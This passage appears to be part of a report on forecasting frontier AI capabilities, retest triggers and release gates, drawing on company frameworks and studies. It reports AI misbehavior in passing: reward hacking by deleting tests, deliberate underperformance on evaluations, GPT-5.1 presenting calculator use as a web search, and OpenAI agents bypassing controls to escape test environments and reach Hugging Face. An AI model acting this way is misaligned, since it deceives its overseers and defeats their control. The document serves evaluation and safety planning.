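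A planned model has no benchmark scores yet, and if it belongs to a new family, its θ and ν are also unknown. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses release dates instead. It compares six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting newer ones. The best method predicted a combined score from the release date and then a benchmark result from that score. Its typical error on the leading models was about 8 percentage points, against 12 or 13 for predicting the result directly from the date. Few leading models were available for testing, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

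They also forecast that in January 2026, agents with simple software around them would score 54 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and that the best available set-ups would score 87 percent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported about 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the highest scores published by then, so the upper forecast was fairly close but a little too high.

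Forecasts like these are least reliable when developers change how they train models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested several ways of using AI judges to estimate a model's ability from its answers on benchmarks that have become too easy. The large errors in early 2025 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Judges that predated these models underestimated them. A forecast based on older models may well miss a large improvement from a new method, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

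Post-training adds more uncertainty, because two models with the same pre-training compute can differ widely in capability afterward. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore forecasts the best performance developers could reach with a given amount of compute, instead of the average. This is more useful for safety planning, because a team preparing safeguards needs to know how capable the model might turn out to be.

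### Checkpoints during pre-training

Once training begins, engineers can measure each checkpoint automatically. A *leading indicator* is a measurement that takes few resources and shows when the team needs a fuller assessment. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring loss on specialized text, such as scientific papers, and running parts of standard benchmarks. Some developers have started to build dashboards that show these measurements during training.

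The Forum says that nobody can yet reliably infer real-world ability from a benchmark gain. A leading indicator is useful mainly for spotting when a model departs from the pattern of earlier ones. If biology scores rise much faster than they did for the previous model, the team can run more thorough tests and, if those confirm the jump, tighten security for the rest of the run. An unexpectedly low score also needs investigating, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

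Scores also vary between checkpoints in the same run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports differences of a few points on a grammar benchmark that were smaller than this ordinary variation, and averages over several checkpoints for that reason. A team that sees a jump at one checkpoint can do the same before raising an alarm.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when in a training run a model would develop *induction*, the ability to complete a repeated pattern. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" has appeared earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". Before a model can do this, it forms a simpler component that uses information from the previous word.

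Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random seed. Induction typically appeared 975 training steps after a simpler component reached a set strength, which gave a warning of about 15 percent of the training run. The loss typically gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then tested the rule on new models without changing it. Its predicted range was correct for all 10 wider models and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language.

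Howe also looked for conditions under which the method fails. In a language where looking back at the previous word was useful in itself, the component formed even in models that Howe had prevented from learning induction, and the rule gave false alarms in all 10 runs. The false alarms disappeared when the rule required an early sign of the behavior as well as the component. In another experiment, halving the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, more than doubled the delay between the component and the ability. Howe then replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, and the new version passed its own test on five new runs.

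Few forecasting studies include a test this demanding, but the models had only two layers, and researchers already knew which component to watch. To forecast an ability like finding security flaws, someone would first have to identify the component behind it.

### What a low score on a checkpoint means

A checkpoint can fail a test because it hasn't learned to give valid answers. Zhao and colleagues showed this with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with four options. They reset the last layers of a small model in 80 different ways, then retrained each copy on news articles mixed with some MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mix, one group of copies scored close to zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they weren't producing valid answers. When the share rose above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored at about the level of guessing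 or higher.

Before treating a low score as evidence that a model lacks an ability, the team must try to elicit that ability. The team can fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on the test's format, put worked examples in the prompt, let the model reason before it answers, and give it suitable tools.

Tools and surrounding software can make a large difference to how well even a finished model performs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up built by Pimpale and colleagues, and 62.2 percent with the best public set-up. A team that tested the model only with the simple set-up would have missed almost half of what it could do.

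An elicitation method that fails on a small model may work on a larger one. Wei and colleagues reported that asking models to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. A method that didn't help before is therefore worth trying again on later checkpoints and larger models.

There is no clear point at which a team has done enough to elicit a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum advises teams to match the effort a realistic attacker could make, and to leave some room for better techniques that people may find after release. Fine-tuning can also go too far, because with enough examples the team may be teaching the model the dangerous skill instead of uncovering it. Early checkpoints remain a weak guide to the final model however well the team elicits them, and the Forum says methods for carrying results from one checkpoint to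 a later one are not yet reliable.

### During reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to earn a high score without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking or reward gaming. A team can test for this by giving the model tasks that allow a shortcut, such as deleting a program's tests, and counting how often the model takes it. The team can also compare the training score with a second score that is not used in training. If the training score keeps rising while the second score stays flat, the model is probably exploiting the scoring.

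These tests can run often because training already produces a huge number of attempts to examine. But a team can plant only the shortcuts it thinks of, and the model may recognize the test.

The best public evidence on predicting such behavior comes from models close to release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, removing that model's last reply, having the new model write another, and using an AI grader to look for misbehavior. In principle, a team could do the same with a reinforcement learning checkpoint once it can hold a conversation.

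The method deals fairly well with models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100 percent of some traditional evaluations. The method also turned up a behavior that nobody had planned to test for, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and concluded after the release that the simulation would have revealed it beforehand.

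In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used simulated deployment to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. They fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across three GPT-5 models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. Where rates changed substantially between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had already caused trouble, was correct in 7.

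But a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, did about as well overall. It was more accurate for 9 of the 20 categories, and the simulation's average score was no better. The simulation helped mainly where behavior had changed, which is where a developer most needs it. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, both in how replies were generated and in how the tools behaved. If the two environments had matched, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

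Agents make this harder because one session can involve hundreds of actions on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original files and a record of past responses. A separate AI judge could then barely tell simulated sessions from real ones. Outsiders can try a less accurate version with public conversations. Its average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. Even with private data, the method can't measure behavior that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages.

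### The near-final model

A full assessment comes near the end of development, when the model resembles the one people will use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the best time to measure a model's maximum ability is usually after it has learned to follow instructions and before developers add safeguards. Tests of the safeguards come afterward.

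A *relative capability assessment*, one of three kinds of assessment the Frontier Model Forum describes, compares a new model with one the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, it probably adds no new biological risk. Most of the work is automated and takes days. Such an assessment is often enough for a model that is weaker than the leading ones or only slightly better than its predecessor. However, benchmarks measure real dangers only indirectly and may completely miss a new ability, such as operating a computer.

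A *bottleneck assessment* starts from what currently prevents people from causing serious harm. If experts think that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the team tests whether the model can make up for that. The tests may include questioning by experts and comparisons with human specialists. For a model close to a threshold, the Forum estimates that the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, and longer if they find something worrying. The assessment can miss a risk if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck, or if an attacker combines two models that each lack something the other has.

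In a *threat simulation assessment*, testers act out a large part of the harmful scenario with safe substitutes. For example, one group of novices attempts a series of laboratory tasks with the model's help, and another group uses only ordinary resources such as web search. The difference in their success shows how much the model helps. For cyberattacks, testers can instead check whether the model finds and exploits new flaws by itself in a test environment.

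This is the most direct evidence of the three, but it still doesn't fully measure the risk. Testers can't have people make a real weapon, and a study that provides a laboratory and clear instructions removes some of the obstacles an attacker would face. A study with too few participants can also miss a real effect.

The Forum gives no standard duration for threat simulations. It calls them extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically instead of for every model. A developer could run one on its current model, then use a quick relative assessment to decide whether the findings still hold for the next one. This works only if the two models are similar, so a much more capable model may need a new simulation just when the developer wants to release it.

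These estimates date from April 2025. Automation may have shortened some of the work since then, but agents that can spend days on a task take longer to test.

Even a thorough assessment covers far fewer requests than a popular model receives. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in testing. They estimated the probability *p* that each request would produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused, and converted it to a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest scores rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted a line to the 10 highest scores and extended it to estimate how risky the riskiest request would be in a much larger set.

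Misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of 10 of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across a wider range of set-ups, the average error was much larger, about 50-fold, though the large errors were mostly for very small probabilities. The forecasting method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

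The method can also require a lot of sampling. When Jones and colleagues checked complete answers instead of calculating the probability of one particular sentence, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate these probabilities and uses the results to forecast risk on requests outside the test set.

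Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on sets of requests at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set. They also assumed that people would keep making the same kinds of request, but after release, attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

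## How to decide when to test again during development

A test result covers one version of a model in one set-up, and developers keep changing both. Some assessments take weeks, so a team can't repeat them after every change and has to decide in advance which changes will require a new test. Most triggers depend on elapsed time, training compute, a jump in a quick measurement, a new training method, or new tools and access.

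### What each trigger point catches and misses

Elapsed time is the easiest trigger to measure. Testing on a fixed schedule also catches improvements that nobody has recorded, such as better prompting. But a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to how fast a model is changing. At OpenAI in 2026, about two months passed between the first note that one agent left for others and the break-in at Hugging Face, so a test every three months could have missed the whole episode. When a model has barely changed, staff still have to repeat a slow assessment.

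*Effective compute* is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of computing, then trains another with the same amount but a better method. If the old method would have needed 300 units to reach the new model's loss, the new model's effective compute is 300, triple that of the previous model. Engineers can estimate the 300 by extending the old method's loss curve. Because they know roughly how much computing a run will use, they can schedule the next test before the run begins.

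Estimating effective compute from pre-training loss works badly for reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing that loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pre-training loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The main difference is that o1 is a reasoning model. A company that relied on pre-training loss alone would have seen almost no reason to test again.

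Raw compute needs no adjustment, but it is a worse guide to when to test again. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations per training run, many far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. A trigger point fixed at 10^26 operations per run would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

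A leading indicator responds to changes in what the model can do, whatever their cause. The team has to decide how large a jump matters. If scores on a biology benchmark normally rise by 2 points a month and vary by about a point between neighboring checkpoints, the team might order a fuller assessment when a score is 4 points above the trend. This stops working when the benchmark becomes too easy, because a model that already scores 98 percent can't gain 4 points. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, so Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, warns that the index may overstate some models' ability. An overstated score leads to an unnecessary test, which is less serious than missing a real jump. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need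 for AI research are getting harder to measure.

A new training method is a good reason to test again, because past trends may no longer apply. This rule would have prompted a new test for o1, since training a model to reason at length was an obvious change. But someone has to judge whether a change is big enough to count, and most changes are small. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which a model practices. Adding one more would hardly count as a new method, but adding 200 might change the model a great deal. So a team can count small changes and test again when they reach a set total.

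A team can easily track new tools and access if it keeps a record of permissions. Unlike with the other trigger points, it can also test before it grants the access. However, the record covers only access that someone grants on purpose. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face got online by bypassing the controls meant to stop them, so no permission changed.

Since these triggers fail in different ways, it makes sense to use several and test at whichever comes first. The calendar sets the longest wait between tests. Most triggers need only start a quick automated test, followed by a full assessment if the result is surprising.

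### The companies' rules

The first company policies used fixed increases in effective compute to decide when to test again. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

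If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles in 3.6 months, rises fourfold in 7.2 months and sixfold in 9.3 months. At that rate, Anthropic's three-month limit would have required a test well before its fourfold rule would have.

Anthropic also set a safety margin between the result that prompts action and the level believed to be dangerous. The margin was sixfold in effective compute, deliberately larger than the fourfold interval between tests. The remaining factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) has to cover tests that understate ability and any training that continues while staff respond. That is a small allowance, given how much elicitation can change a score.

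All three companies have since loosened or dropped these rules:

- **Anthropic** kept the fourfold figure in its October 2024 version but lengthened the three months to six. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, relies on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months.
- **OpenAI** dropped its twofold rule in April 2025. The framework now covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, along with updates and changes in access that could plausibly take a system past a capability threshold. The company's May 2026 governance framework adds the trigger points it records when it accepts a risk.
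- **Google DeepMind** replaced its sixfold rule in February 2025 with "alert thresholds". It sets these low enough to give a warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next test, and it may test more often if progress speeds up.

One reason for the changes was that testing took a lot of work. Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation, and disclosed that it had once finished a set of tests three days late. Another reason was that post-training improvements were hard to measure, and Anthropic counted them in months because it had no better way to measure their effect. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, probably made effective compute seem an even poorer guide, although the companies haven't said how much this influenced them.

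Google DeepMind's approach is the most sensible of the three on paper, because it ties the testing interval to the rate of progress and the size of the margin. Outsiders can't easily check it, though. Someone with access to the training records could tell whether a company had tested at every fourfold rise, but "more often if progress speeds up" leaves nearly everything to the company's judgment.

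*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found some commitment on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the 12 policies published by December 2025, all except those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. A policy that mentions frequency can still commit the company to little.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, judged the same 12 companies more harshly. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored their policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. On risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring, the median was 21 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point in that category would have scored 54 percent. The category also covers security and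 safeguards against misuse, so these figures are only a rough guide to how good the companies' retest rules are.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may well test more often than its policy requires.

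### How long a team can safely wait

A team can work out the longest safe interval between tests from how fast the model is improving and how large the safety margin is. Suppose a company believes that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The company decides to act when a test shows that the model can complete 10-hour tasks, a fourfold margin.

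In the worst case, the model scores just under 10 hours on a test and work continues. If tests understate ability by a factor of 1.5, the model can already handle tasks that take almost 15 hours. If its ability doubles every four months, it will go from 15 hours to 40 hours in about 5.7 months. The next test and the response to it take a month, so the company has to start that test within about 4.7 months.

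In general, let *d* be the number of months in which ability doubles, *M* the safety margin, *E* the factor by which tests understate ability, and *L* the number of months needed for testing and response. After an interval of *I* months plus the delay *L*, ability has grown by a factor of 2^((*I* + *L*)/*d*). Starting from a true level *E* times the measured one, it must stay within the margin:

*E* × 2^((*I* + *L*)/*d*) ≤ *M*

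Solving for the interval gives:

*I* ≤ *d* × log₂(*M*/*E*) − *L*

With *M* = 4, *E* = 1.5 and *L* = 1, the interval is at most 4.7 months when *d* is four, and 1.8 months when *d* is two. Halving *d* cuts the interval by more than half because testing and response still take a month.

The company can get some of that time back. With ability doubling every two months, cutting the delay from a month to a week extends the interval from 1.8 months to about 2.6. Keeping the month's delay but acting at 5 hours instead of 10, which doubles the margin, extends it from 1.8 months to 3.8. But with a lower threshold, the company will interrupt its work sooner, possibly for a model that is still far from dangerous.

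The formula depends above all on steady growth. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index started rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. A company that had set its interval using the slower rate would have been waiting too long between tests without knowing it. Sudden jumps are a bigger problem, because a single threefold improvement would use up the whole margin in the hacking example, whatever the interval.

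It also needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful. Task length works because 20 hours is twice as long as 10. An index such as Epoch's has no natural zero, so a score of 150 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 75. With such an index, a team can instead subtract the possible error from the margin, both in points, and divide the result by the points the model gains each month. If the margin is 6 points, the error is 2 and the model gains a point a month, the team has four months, or three after allowing a month for testing and response.

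*E* is probably the hardest number to estimate, because the team would have to know how well the model could do with better elicitation than anyone has tried. The formula also assumes that the error stays about the same from test to test. If a model learns to underperform deliberately, the second result could look no worse than the first even though the model has become more dangerous. If *E* is as large as *M*, the result of the formula is negative and no schedule is safe. The team then has to improve its tests or lower its threshold before continuing.

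### When progress speeds up

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and answers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

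*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR reached the estimate. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. A company that scheduled its tests by raw compute could therefore have tested about as often as before while its models improved twice as fast.

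The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Still, the range can be put into the formula. The calculation below assumes that a dangerous ability previously doubled every four months, and uses the same margin, error and delay as the hacking example.

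| Speed of progress compared with before | New doubling time | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 months | 4.7 months |
| 1.1 times | 3.6 months | 4.1 months |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 months | 3.0 months |
| 2 times | 2.0 months | 1.8 months |
| 2.9 times | 1.4 months | 1.0 month |

METR didn't measure a four-month doubling time for hacking or any other dangerous ability, and progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier ones. The intervals are therefore only examples, which Anthropic shouldn't adopt as they stand. But they show that a schedule written a year earlier could now be too slow. On these assumptions, testing every three months would have been frequent enough at the old rate but not at twice that rate.

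A rule that requires a test for every new model adjusts to some of this automatically. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. Testing each would have meant a test every month or two.

A slow assessment isn't enough by itself when a model's ability grows quickly. If testing and response took 11 weeks, the length of METR's study, and ability doubled every two months, the longest safe interval between assessments would be about nine days. The company would need quicker tests between its full assessments, or a much wider margin.

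Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research shows how uncertain these measurements can be. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August described the overall speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

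METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. An early warning threshold is supposed to prompt action while there is still time, so it would be safer to treat it as crossed whenever the plausible range includes it.

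### Perplexity as a shared trigger point

Each company currently chooses its own trigger points for retesting, and a company that stops to test more often than its rivals may fall behind. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measurement that all of them could use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text.

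To calculate perplexity, engineers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

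OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to today's methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

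One METR employee, speaking personally in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considered perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A better training recipe lowers perplexity even when compute stays the same. Engineers can also measure perplexity automatically throughout pre-training.

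But loss misses what a model learns in post-training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's loss figures and three objections. The most serious is that loss can rank models in the wrong order. According to 凤凰网, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

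OpenAI's history supports the objection. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. Reasoning models made large gains during those years, and a trigger point based on perplexity would have given almost no warning of them. But in 2026 OpenAI's loss fell steeply, so the same trigger point would have led to several tests.

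Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 percent as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to those models, especially since a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into post-training.

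A related objection from Kaplan is that the limit could push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. It also has a commercial interest in how any common limit works, but the July break-in at Hugging Face lends the concern some support, because OpenAI's training had reinforced the behavior that led to it.

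Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another divides it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second appears better per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters fixes this if everyone uses the same test text.

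A company could also raise its model's perplexity on purpose. Kaplan argues that changes to training could worsen perplexity without making the model weaker, which would let a company avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage would be easy but thinks most other measurements would be easier to manipulate. Outside checks on the training process might catch obvious cases. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that, even without manipulation, the more accurate of two models won't always have the better perplexity, because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is.

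Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: general ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what matters, but each is harder than loss to measure and to compare between companies.

On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made perplexity part of a broader proposal for shared safety standards. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

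That criticism is too harsh if companies use perplexity to decide when to test. A fall in perplexity shows that pre-training has improved the model, which is a good reason to look more closely, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test. It would be much riskier to treat a model as safe because its perplexity is still above the limit. Companies could start using perplexity as a trigger now, even before they agree on a limit, as long as they keep separate triggers for reinforcement learning, new tools and elapsed time.

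## How a gate is set: evidence, thresholds and who decides

After a team reaches a trigger point and runs its tests, someone has to decide whether work may continue. It helps to set the terms of that decision before the results arrive, because people who want to launch can nearly always find a reason to discount one bad score. Sometimes the reason is valid, which makes the bad reasons harder to spot.

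### The parts of a gate

Suppose the retailer wants its refund assistant to start paying refunds without an employee's approval. With invented numbers, the gate might look like this:

| Part of the gate | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the assistant may pay refunds of up to $100 on its own |
| Question | How often can a dishonest customer talk it into a refund they have no right to? |
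| Evidence | 2,000 scripted attempts on the complete system, and two days of free attempts by staff |
| Level believed dangerous | More than 10 successes in 2,000 (0.5%) |
| Threshold for approval | At most 4 successes (0.2%) |
| Who decides | The head of customer service, with a veto for the fraud manager |
| Default | If any evidence is missing, employees keep approving refunds |
| Outcomes | 0 to 4 successes: proceed. 5 to 10: proceed, with a $20 limit. More than 10: hold and repair. Still more than 10 after two repairs: stop |
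| Approval lapses | After six months, or when the model, instructions, refund tool or returns policy changes |

The gap between 0.2 and 0.5 percent is the safety margin. It allows for luck in the sample and for customers who think of tricks the testers didn't. The second reason is probably more important. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a forum discussion of an early company policy, includes the argument that no small team can draw out a model's abilities as fully as the internet will after release, so thresholds have to allow for what the testers missed.

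The fraud manager has a veto because advice is easy to ignore. The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security months before the company's models broke out of their test environment. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Leadership can therefore reject a correct recommendation to meet a release date.

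A team that holds a model back should state what would end the hold. Otherwise it is unclear whether the team is repairing the model or abandoning it. Press reports disagreed about this in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026. Beaumont called it a delay, whereas Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the model.

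Approval with conditions often means limiting who gets access. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI offers its strongest cyberdefense and life science capabilities only to specialists it has vetted, through its Daybreak and Rosalind programs.

Approval should also lapse when its basis changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes one such rule. Under EU requirements, OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. The requirements also oblige it to revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or a new integration raises the risk. New evidence can end an approval too, as in July 2026, when OpenAI suspended staff access to its long-running model.

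### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Some tests can show that a model is almost certainly not dangerous, and others can show that it is. Few tests can do both.

Evaluators can rule out a danger by testing a model on something easier than the harmful act. To break into a well-defended server, for example, a model must at least be able to exploit a well-known flaw planted in a small program. If it can't do that after serious elicitation, the server is probably safe from it. But success shows little, since plenty of computer science students can do the same. To show that the model could break into the server, evaluators need a test close to a real attack, such as a realistic network with defenders and unpublished flaws.

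Easy tests are usually quick, so it makes sense to run them first. Suppose a company screens 1,000 model versions, 100 of them dangerous. A one-day test flags 98 of the dangerous versions and 360 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 2 of the 542 versions it clears are dangerous. About 21 percent of the 458 flagged versions are dangerous, so a flag is mainly a reason to look more closely. If a full assessment takes 20 days, giving it only to flagged versions cuts the total testing time from 20,000 days to 10,160, including the screening.

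METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models trail the leading ones. It begins with low-cost preliminary tests and applies its thresholds for hazardous capabilities only to models that have passed an earlier level.

Screening saves less as models improve. A leading model passes most of the easy tests, so they can no longer show that it lacks dangerous capabilities, and the company has to run the slow assessments every time. Screening can also clear a dangerous model if the model underperforms on purpose or the testers fail to bring out its full abilities.

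The gate's default matters most when a model falls between the two kinds of test, so that the company can't show that it is safe or that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's Astra was in the same position for several weeks in 2026. Preliminary evidence led OpenAI to tighten its controls in August, and by September 1 the company had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

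### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed level, such as 4 successful frauds in 2,000 attempts. A relative threshold compares the new version with an old one, usually in the form "no worse than the last version".

Relative thresholds are popular because they don't require anyone to decide how much harm is acceptable. They are also less affected by flaws in the test. If the scripted customers are too polite, both versions will look safer than they are, but the comparison may still be sound. And a relative threshold catches a regression that leaves the model within the absolute limit.

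Small losses add up when each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer in 1 percent of conversations, and the rule lets each monthly version's error rate be up to a tenth higher than the previous version's. If every version uses the full allowance, the assistant is wrong in 3.1 percent of conversations after a year (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1), even though every version passed. A rule that allows no worsening has a milder form of the same problem, because a test can't detect very small differences. Comparing each version with one fixed reference version prevents most of this.

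A new version can also cause more harm even if it is no worse per action. If an agent takes ten times as many actions on each task and the same proportion are unauthorized, it will take ten times as many unauthorized actions per task. For most products, it is therefore sensible to require a new version to pass both an absolute limit and a comparison with the previous version.

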